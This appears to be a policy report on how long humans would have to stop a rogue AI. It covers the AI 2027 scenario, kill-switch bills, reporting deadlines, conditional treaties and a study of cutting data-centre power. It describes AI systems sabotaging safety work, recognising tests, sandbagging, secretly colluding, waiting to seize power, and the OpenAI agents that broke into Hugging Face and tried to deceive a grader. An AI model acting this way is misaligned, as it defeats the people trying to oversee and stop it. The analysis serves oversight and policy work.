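| August | The White House realises that AI now dominates AI research | A small group plans for a rogue AI; officials and OpenBrain agree on an emergency shutdown system |
| September | Agent-3 finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work; researchers circulate a memo | OpenBrain keeps using it |
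| October | A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo | Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a new oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
| November | China offers large concessions in return for a pause | The president refuses |
| December | Senior officials come to rely on advice from Agent-5, which is secretly loyal to Agent-4 | None |

*AI 2027* describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future. The response window therefore lasts about a year if it opens with January's test results, or about four months if it opens with the evidence of sabotage in September. For the next two and a half years, most people believe that all is well. The AI attacks openly only in mid-2030, when it kills most people with biological weapons.

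In the ending where humans lose, the existing oversight committee hears both sides and votes within weeks of the leak, while a shutdown would still work, so slow institutions are not the main reason for the loss. In the other ending, which starts from the same decision, the committee chooses to slow down and humans stay in control. Congress would also have had time to act, since the emergency laws of 2001 and 2020 passed one to seven weeks after the events that prompted them.

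The committee has time to vote on a pause, but not to reach the agreement with China that would make a pause attractive. DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause longer than that would give up the lead unless China paused too. Even the Montreal Protocol took nine months to negotiate, and an AI treaty would also need a way to check that both countries obeyed it.

AI 2027 estimates that the changes it places in 2027, from an AI that mostly does a research engineer's job to one that surpasses all humans at everything, could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, which gives a range of ten weeks to five years. When the scenario was published in April 2025, 2027 was considered the most likely single year for such systems, but the median estimates were somewhat later.

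*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also published the AI 2027 scenario, concluded that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, the 32 months from the scenario's publication to December 2027 would become about 49, and the last chance for control would come in May 2029. The slower start is weak evidence of how long the window between warning and irreversibility would last, because progress in 2025 depended mostly on people and computing power, while the forecast for 2027 depends on how much AI speeds up its own development.

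### How outdated a rule becomes

People would feel they had less time to respond if new technology kept changing the problem while they deliberated. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5), whereas human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

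Suppose AI systems and humans do equal amounts of research today. A year later, AI systems would do 25 times as much and humans about 4% more, so total research would have grown thirteenfold. Discoveries would grow by less. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and they expect limits on electricity and chips to eventually slow AI growth. They still think a tenfold acceleration is likely.

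Some forecasters expect that human deliberation would not speed up along with technological progress, even with AI advisers. If technology advanced at ten times its normal pace, about 31 years' worth of ordinary technological change would happen in the 37 months it took to pass the EU AI Act.

A narrower measure uses an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *AI 2027* cites findings by METR that the horizon for coding tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(T/d) during a procedure that takes T months.

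| Procedure | Months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, from the attacks | 1.5 | 0.4 doublings (1.3×) | 0.2 doublings (1.2×) |
| Any 12-month procedure | 12 | 3 doublings (8×) | 1.7 doublings (3.3×) |
| Average EU law settled at first reading | 17 | 4.3 doublings (19×) | 2.4 doublings (5.4×) |
| EU AI Act, to final approval | 37 | 9.3 doublings (about 600×) | 5.3 doublings (39×) |

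METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or about four doublings a year, though later estimates by others returned to about four months. METR also considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The larger factors in the table therefore come from extending the trend beyond the range where anyone can measure it well.

Suppose legislators begin drafting a law when the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, and the law would impose strict controls on any future system that can do 40 hours of work. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the first such system appears after a little more than five months. If the law takes a year, the best system's horizon will have reached 128 hours by then, and tests designed for week-long tasks may no longer reveal what it can do.

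This arithmetic measures how outdated a rule becomes, not how fast an AI system acts. A system with a 16-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 16 hours in minutes or in days. The Hugging Face agents acted about every 22 seconds. A longer horizon would have let them carry out longer plans without failing, but would not necessarily have made each action faster. The number of doublings also does not give the length of the response window, because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI system would need to escape human control.

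General rules, such as a duty to report any system that leaves its operator's control, age more slowly than lists of dangerous abilities.

### Warnings that people miss or dispute

The response window opens with the first detectable sign, but people may not recognise the sign until much later. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. If an AI system behaved well only during tests, its overseers would have test records showing good behaviour.

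In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 recognises its safety tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. But Agent-3, an older model that monitors it, finds that copies of Agent-4 with random noise added do better at some safety research. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, so it is as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do that work badly. Probes that look for deceptive thoughts in Agent-4's internal activity also raise alarms, though they sometimes do so for harmless models.

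Such evidence can leave reasonable people divided. Suppose officials begin with a 10% estimate that a model is working against its makers, and a probe raises an alarm for 80% of such models but also for 30% of harmless ones. After one alarm, the chance that the model is hostile is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 23%

Three independent alarms in a row would raise the probability to about 68%. If the probes share a flaw, the later alarms would raise it much less, and officials could spend weeks arguing over whether such a flaw exists.

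They could act without settling that argument. Under the earlier rule for false alarms, a 23% chance of a hostile model justifies a halt if missing a real threat would be more than about three and a half times as bad as halting unnecessarily. The committee in the scenario votes to continue partly because its members think an unnecessary halt would give China the lead, which they consider almost as bad as missing a real threat. Better evidence would help such a committee, and so would an arrangement that made pausing less damaging.

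People can also grow used to warnings. By late 2027 in the scenario, they remember that earlier fears about AI-enabled biological weapons and disinformation came to nothing, so they dismiss new warnings. OpenAI's staff also dismissed a real alert about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

However, a hostile AI might reveal itself by attacking too early. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks premature attacks are extremely likely if the pessimists' assumptions are right. An AI system might overestimate its chances, or become desperate while its developers are still training it. A failed attack would give people a clear event to respond to, which the legislatures that acted fast also had. If 20 separately trained systems were hostile and each had an independent 10% chance of attacking too early, the chance of at least one early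 attack would be about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰).

That figure is too optimistic if the systems resemble one another, because they might all be equally patient. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup in December 2027, but it waits because humans could probably still switch it off. The scenario assumes that the AI judges its own position well. The Hugging Face agents misjudged theirs and spent days trying to deceive a grader that apparently did not exist. If more capable systems make similar mistakes, people will get more warning than they do in the scenario, but it will help only if they treat a failed attack as worse than a software fault.

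Slower progress could give people more warnings, but they might make less use of each one. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people would probably halt a single project if there were a clear case that it might cause a sudden takeoff. When abilities grow gradually, researchers are more likely to take each small step without reviewing the risk. The main counterargument, which the post also gives, is that people could experiment on weaker AI systems before dangerous ones exist, though this helps only if weak systems go wrong in the same ways as strong ones.

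### The case for a long window

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades rather than suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and the still slower work of adopting them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to reorganise buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work long before anyone gave it control over something important, and that problems would show up in that earlier work.

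Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for hospitals, courts and power grids, whose managers have good reasons to be cautious. But adoption elsewhere has been quick. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, although very unevenly between countries. Those figures don't measure how many people rely on AI for serious work, the kind of use Narayanan and Kapoor mainly have in mind.

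A better reply is that a dangerous AI might not need wide adoption. In *AI 2027*, the decisive changes happen inside one company, which can use its own models without waiting for customers or regulators. In that scenario, new medicines are still moving slowly through the American drug regulator in 2028, months after humans have lost control. A good record on minor tasks also gives little reassurance about a system that behaves well to gain trust. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think developers can learn to detect it. Whether they are right may affect the time between warning and irreversibility more than the speed of adoption does.

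Shortages of resources could also slow AI progress. Even *AI 2027* assumes a severe shortage of computing power for experiments. In March 2027 of its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at 30 times human speed, yet its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. *Superintelligence 6* cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who expects slower processes elsewhere to limit the gains from faster thinking, and the economist Robin Hanson, who doubts that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that shortages of data or energy will slow or halt progress before 2030, but also that progress will continue at current rates or accelerate dramatically.

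Only some of these obstacles would lengthen the response window. If experiments need scarce chips, AI improves more slowly and people have more time to notice and respond. If robots and factories take years to build, a hostile AI has to keep humans alive for longer, but people may already have lost the ability to stop it. In the scenario, building the robot economy takes more than two years, all after the point of no return. A shortage of robots helps people only if they discover the danger while the AI still depends on their labour and can then agree to withhold it.

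Evidence from September 2026 somewhat supports the case for a long window. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign that the gains were speeding up further gains. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), also interpreted the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. In the same month, however, Anthropic claimed that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though it used its own models to judge this.

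These findings can all be correct. AI could do a growing share of the work while computing power or human judgement still limited the pace. A modest acceleration would also be hard to detect. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026, but overall AI progress speeds up by only 25% because better algorithms account for only about half of it. A steady index is therefore good evidence that no explosion had begun by September 2026, but weak evidence that none will begin within a few years.

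The two camps disagree more about dates than about policy. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), writers from both sides agreed that AI was a normal technology for now, but that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one. Such monitoring would be useful under either forecast, because it has little downside if the window between warning and irreversibility is long and leaves more of that window for action if it is short.

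### What scenarios can establish

A detailed scenario is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that he and his co-authors chose a specific story, though a vague one is more likely to be true, because a specific story gives people something to examine. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰). But humans could lose control in many other ways, so that outcome could still be likely even if this particular sequence is not.

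AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. These make the scenario more coherent and may have exposed mistakes its authors would have missed, but the scenario is not evidence of how often such a crisis would end in disaster. AI 2027 itself compares guessing the strategy of a superhuman AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The record of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, gives some reason to take him seriously. A scenario he wrote in 2021 anticipated large training runs and restrictions on chip exports, but those were developments in technology and policy, not the behaviour of a hostile AI.

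If the events in the scenario *AI 2027* are possible, people may see signs of danger and still fail to respond, and a long period of apparent calm does not guarantee that there is still time to respond. The scenario also gives a reason to watch whether AI reasoning stays readable. *AI 2027* assumes that by 2027 AI models will do much of their reasoning in a form that humans cannot read. It says that if the models that first automate AI research still reason mostly in honest, readable English, people will find misaligned goals much easier to notice, and the story will be considerably more hopeful.

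## Laws and commitments that set AI triggers in advance

Legislators can decide in advance what would justify halting an AI model by passing conditional legislation, which creates powers or duties that begin only when a defined event occurs. Several legislatures have considered or passed such laws for AI, and companies have made similar promises about their own models. The time these laws and promises would save depends largely on their wording.

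### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but would not need their agreement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026.

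The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An order requires a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
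- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

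Only the item about deaths and damage requires anyone to have suffered harm, so an order could come early. But the secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred", and strong evidence that one is about to occur would not be enough. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, as saying that it lets the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". That is a broader power than the bill gives. The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" in a passage about the graduated measures that companies might have to keep ready, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or going back to an earlier version.

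A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The bill sets no limit in hours for carrying out an order, but the company would have to confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

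Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, $20 million is about 15 days' income. For one that earns $20 billion, it is just over a third of a day's income, and such a company might prefer to pay while it contested the order.

The coverage rules have two weaknesses. Read literally, the revenue test would exempt the newest models, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The cost threshold would also become outdated. If the cost of training a model of a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a company could match today's $300 million model for $100 million next year, and the bill would not cover the new model. The secretary would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, which could fix these problems if officials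 kept up.

### Applying the act to the July breach

Lieu's office presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. But the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. The public outcry therefore can't explain the bill's wording, though it may explain when the sponsors introduced it.

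The wording does not clearly cover the attack. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws), and OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI was also still testing one of the two models internally and not yet offering it to anyone. Anadolu Agency concludes that the attack would not necessarily have activated the law, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raises the same doubt.

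The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's production servers were not one. But it leaves "other structured testing" undefined, so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the whole episode was part of a structured test. Officials would have had to settle that question during the emergency.

There is a good reason for the exclusion. Researchers deliberately provoke models into deceiving them or resisting shutdown, and without the exclusion every successful experiment would be a reportable incident. An exclusion that ended once a system affected computers outside the test would protect this research while leaving an attack like the one in July reportable.

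Even if the bill had been law and the exclusion had not applied, the reporting deadline would have come too late to stop the attack.

| OpenAI becomes aware | Report due | Situation by then |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, first alert about the test | 12 July | Agents already on Hugging Face's production servers |
| 19 July, alert that led to a shutdown | 3 August | Attack over for three weeks, main model stopped for nine days |

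The duty to maintain a working off switch might have helped more, since OpenAI took six days to shut down the main model and overlooked another version. A company that had to show regulators a complete list of running copies would probably have been quicker.

The bill would also have done little for Australia. OpenAI discovered the breach of the Medicare portal on 11 August, so a 15-day deadline would have required a report by 26 August, about two weeks before OpenAI wrote to the Australian agency. But that report would have gone to the Department of Homeland Security, and the bill requires neither the company nor the department to warn the victim.

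Lieu's office also complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* dates the episode to 12 June. The kill switch bill would not have authorised that order, because a dangerous ability is not a covered incident until the model uses it. A broad existing law may therefore let officials act sooner than a precise new one, though with less clarity about when they may do so.

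### Whether Congress will pass it

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. The tracker PolicyRisk lists at least eleven co-sponsors by 5 October, two of them Republicans, and no recorded votes. Lieu says Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, which ends on 3 January 2027. The bill would have to pass both chambers and be signed by the president, who called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If the bill lapses, its prospects may improve in the new House, where Democrats will have a majority and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post.

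Even a law signed on 3 January would not immediately require companies to have an off switch. The department would have 90 days, until early April, to write that rule. The secretary could issue orders without the rule, so for those three months the secretary could order a shutdown that a company had never prepared to carry out.

The FRONTIER Act would cover part of what the kill switch bill leaves out. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The secretary could therefore act before the harm occurred and while a model was still in development, but deciding whether a risk is "imminent" takes much more judgement than counting deaths. Jay Obernolte, one of the act's two authors, hoped in September for a November hearing and said the act could be part of a combined bill ready for a floor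 vote in December, as Saxena reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). By the end of November, the other author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Her version would add audits of companies that use AI to build new models with little human involvement.

### The British shutdown proposal

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding a shutdown power to a cyber security bill before Parliament. His clause, UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), has a more forward-looking trigger than H.R. 9917.

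| | AI Kill Switch Act | British clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident "has occurred" | AI has contributed to a breach or failure of an important network, and this poses a "catastrophic risk" |
| Who judges | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of state, on "reasonable grounds" |
| Permitted action | Anything from suspending accounts to a full shutdown | Shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems in it |
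| Deadline | Company reports an incident within 15 days | Minister reports to Parliament within 7 days of an order |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Criminal offence for breaking the rules on preparation |
| Status | In a House committee | Proposed in the Commons; government opposes the idea |

The British clause would also require data centre operators to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. H.R. 9917 does not mention exercises.

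The clause's text does not support Andrea Miotti's claim, reported in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, that it would also help if someone were developing superintelligent AI on British soil. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, worked with Sobel on the clause. An emergency requires that an AI system has already contributed to a compromised network and is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to essential services. A secret model inside a laboratory would meet neither condition. The clause would require only regular reports to Parliament on such systems as possible causes of emergencies. Ministers would also have to write regulations before the shutdown power existed.

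Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords in September. The government rejected the idea on 11 September (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). A government spokesperson argued that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models there would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. The government also considered companies responsible for developing their products safely, and it promised to keep studying the risks through the AI Security Institute. Officials were still considering narrower measures.

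The government is right that Britain cannot shut down a model in an American data centre, but that is no reason to forgo the power to shut down one in Britain, and an AI system trying to spread would benefit from access to computers in many countries. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, supported the shutdown power but thought it solved only half the problem, because Britain depends so heavily on foreign technology companies (ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

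The government's own amendments to the same bill, listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), would let a minister order providers of essential services to stop using, disable or modify a supplier's products if these could create a risk to national security. In urgent cases, ministers could extend the power to new kinds of provider at once, but the extension would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved it. The power has a much lower threshold than Sobel's "catastrophic risk", and ministers could probably use it to cut a hospital or power company off from a dangerous AI model. This would protect those customers, but the model would keep running.

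### Deadlines for reporting incidents

More governments have required reports than have created shutdown powers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports from developers of the most advanced models. The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary 2025 code of practice sets the deadlines in days.

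| Rule | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cyber breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
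| AI Kill Switch Act | 15 days | $2 million a day | In committee |

In all four cases the company decides whether an incident has happened, and the deadline starts when it discovers or becomes aware of the incident. The deadlines can therefore shorten only the delay before the company tells the government, not how long the company takes to detect an incident. A 72-hour deadline would have cut OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case from 30 days to three.

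Even these deadlines are long given how fast an AI system can act. At the pace of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a system could take about 12,000 actions in 72 hours and 59,000 in 15 days. Even if someone had noticed the first action of that attack, a five-day deadline starting then would have expired after the attack ended.

California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the July attack injured nobody. The attack might still have counted under a separate category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. That category applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Company lawyers could spend much of the 15 days deciding whether those conditions were met.

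A company may also have good reasons not to report. Suppose a report would cost it $50 million in lost business, and without one, the chance of anyone finding out is 10%. A company that cared only about money would stay silent unless the fine exceeded $500 million ($50 million / 0.1). California's maximum is $1 million, and a fine of $2 million a day would take 250 days to reach $500 million. H.R. 9917 would lower the cost of reporting by exempting the reports from freedom-of-information laws, but outsiders then couldn't check how the department responded. Companies do sometimes report more than the law requires, as OpenAI did after the July attack.

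China has shorter deadlines, but they come from general rules on cyber security. Since November 2025, operators of critical information infrastructure have had to report significant incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. These deadlines help only if someone notices the incident and is willing to tell a superior. In early 2025, China's government also added AI safety to the risks in its national emergency plan, which already covered dangers such as epidemics. The plan gives officials an existing chain of command to use in an AI emergency, but it sets no public threshold for when a misbehaving model becomes one.

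### Promises that companies can rewrite

Before most of these laws existed, AI companies had begun to set triggers for themselves. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the general form of these commitments. A company promises to have protections Y in place if a model can do X, and to delay the model if they are not ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon, the company would need strong protection against misuse and theft before releasing it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves.

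These triggers have an advantage over H.R. 9917 because they depend on what a model can do, so they can take effect before any incident. But the company must test for the ability in question, and models may underperform on such tests. A company can allow for this by acting when it cannot rule the ability out. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed its weapons threshold.

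About a week before applying those protections, however, Anthropic relaxed one of them, so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It made a larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

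Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. If a careful company pauses, a careless one may build the dangerous system first. This is a serious argument, but it applies equally to the original promise, and competition was already intense in 2023. A pledge to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, which is usually when competitors are close, and Anthropic has now exempted that case.

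Other companies made similar exceptions for themselves. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Defenders of such policies can fairly reply that a published promise is better than none because outsiders can see when a company weakens it, though this helps voters and legislators more than anyone responding to an emergency.

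Laws are harder to rewrite, because everyone with a veto must agree, but legislators can weaken them too. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that cut the fines by 90% and removed the ban, which was the part of the act that could have stopped a dangerous model.

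In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of AI capabilities. WLRN reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. If all four companies slowed down together, none would have to fear losing ground to the others. But they have not said what event would require them to slow down, or who would decide whether it had happened.

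### Red lines and conditional treaties

A red line is a limit agreed in advance that is meant to trigger a stated response when crossed. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published during the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, with strong means of enforcement. It left the choice of limits to governments, but its organisers suggested several, including bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission and on systems that people cannot switch off immediately if they lose control of them. Governments had not reached such an agreement by the beginning of December 2026.

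Scientists from China and the West had proposed more specific lines in Beijing in March 2024. One would prohibit AI systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial losses or equivalent harm. OpenAI's agents plainly carried out a cyberattack, but Hugging Face and OpenAI could argue for a long time about whether the harm was serious enough. A ban on any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers would be easier to apply, but it would also cover trivial cases, for which states might not accept a severe response.

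The broadest triggers are the hardest to apply. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September would ban "artificial superintelligence", which they define partly as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Some AI models already exceed most people at mathematics or programming but fail at tasks people find easy, so officials would have to decide which abilities count, how many a system needs and whom to compare it with. The definition also includes systems capable of dominating humans, but by the time anyone could demonstrate that a system had that ability, it might be too late, or nearly too late, to stop it.

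A conditional treaty would commit states to a common response if AI crossed such a line. In 2024, Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed one in *Time*. States would agree now to halt unsafe training if AI came too close to escaping human control, so they would not have to negotiate during the emergency. Their AI safety institutes would judge when AI had come too close. Governments that doubt the danger would give up little by signing, because if they are right, the halt would never begin.

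Judging whether a model is dangerous would still be difficult. Suppose five national institutes examine a model, and each has a 60% chance of recognising a dangerous model and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm over a harmless one.

| Needed to start the halt | Real danger recognised | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one institute | 99% | 23% |
| Three of the five | 68% | 0.1% |
| All five | 8% | Almost never |

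A consensus rule would make the treaty nearly useless in this example, while letting any single institute start the halt would cause a false alarm for almost one harmless model in four. A reasonable compromise might be to let one institute start a short halt, which three would have to confirm within days. These figures assume that the institutes judge independently, but they might all depend on information from the same company, and each would answer to a government with a stake in the result. A state whose companies were ahead would have a strong reason to doubt the evidence, and a rival would have a reason to believe it too easily. France, Germany and the United Kingdom waited more than four years to restore sanctions on Iran, even though uranium enrichment is much easier to measure than an AI system's intentions.

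### Misuse and false reassurance

Some critics think shutdown laws would do more harm than good. Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expects officials to misuse the power or create unforeseen problems. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he calls a government switch over any communications technology "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abuse it. He adds that American law does not govern Chinese systems, so the burden would fall on American companies. *Reason* compares the AI Kill Switch Act to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which Congress abandoned partly because it could have threatened free speech.

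An order against one company's model would leave the rest of the internet running, so the comparison with 2010 is weaker than it looks. The bill also requires that orders be proportionate and that the secretary explain them to Congress. But its wording partly justifies Thierer's worry. AI models often pursue goals that their developers did not quite intend, for instance by cheating on programming tasks, so a secretary who wanted to punish a company could probably find a covered incident. The company would first appeal to that same secretary. The British clause offers better protection against such abuse, and its safeguards need not delay a shutdown. The High Court could cancel the measures or order compensation, and ministers would have to seek a debate in both Houses as soon as practicable.

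Thierer also objects that companies might do only what the law requires and stop competing on safety, leaving the public with a "false baseline of safety". The bill's supporters expect the opposite. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", since customers will trust developers who can stop their systems. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI replies more directly that no law now guarantees that a company can shut its own model down. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring that ability. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, however, and the poll doesn't show whether the requirement would work.

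Steinhauser has the stronger case on the duty to maintain an off switch, because OpenAI's six-day shutdown suggests that a leading company could not be relied on to have a fast one. Thierer is more persuasive about reassurance. If voters believed that the government could switch off a rogue AI, they might press less for better monitoring, and the bill provides little monitoring beyond companies' reports on themselves. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, who also supports the bill, concedes that more work is needed on superintelligent systems. Adding the British clause's compulsory exercises to H.R. 9917 would reduce the danger of false reassurance, because officials would learn from a failed rehearsal that a company's switch did not work while there was still time to fix it.

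## Studies and exercises on stopping an AI in time

In October 2026, researchers led by the political scientist Jeff Colgan of Brown University published a study of shutting down an AI system by cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that if an AI system escaped its operator's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could swiftly cut its power within the law.

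### A ladder of six responses

Colgan and his co-authors arrange the possible responses as a ladder, with a power cut at the top because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from networks and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
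| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, data centre landlords | One missed connection could be enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
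| 6 | Disconnect the site from the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face ended low on this ladder, after Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials and OpenAI shut down its own model. Colgan and colleagues reserve the power cut for cases in which such steps fail. This could happen if the developer refuses to act or can't, if the AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or if the people involved don't agree quickly enough that the system is out of control.

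If each of these four failures had an independent 10% chance, all four would occur together in only 1 in 10,000 cases (0.1⁴). But they would not be independent if the AI system were hostile, because it could try to cause all of them by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

### When officials would want to cut the power

The study concentrates on a mid-range scenario, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware, but no developer can switch off the software. It leaves out threats to civilisation because officials facing one might disregard the legal obstacles.

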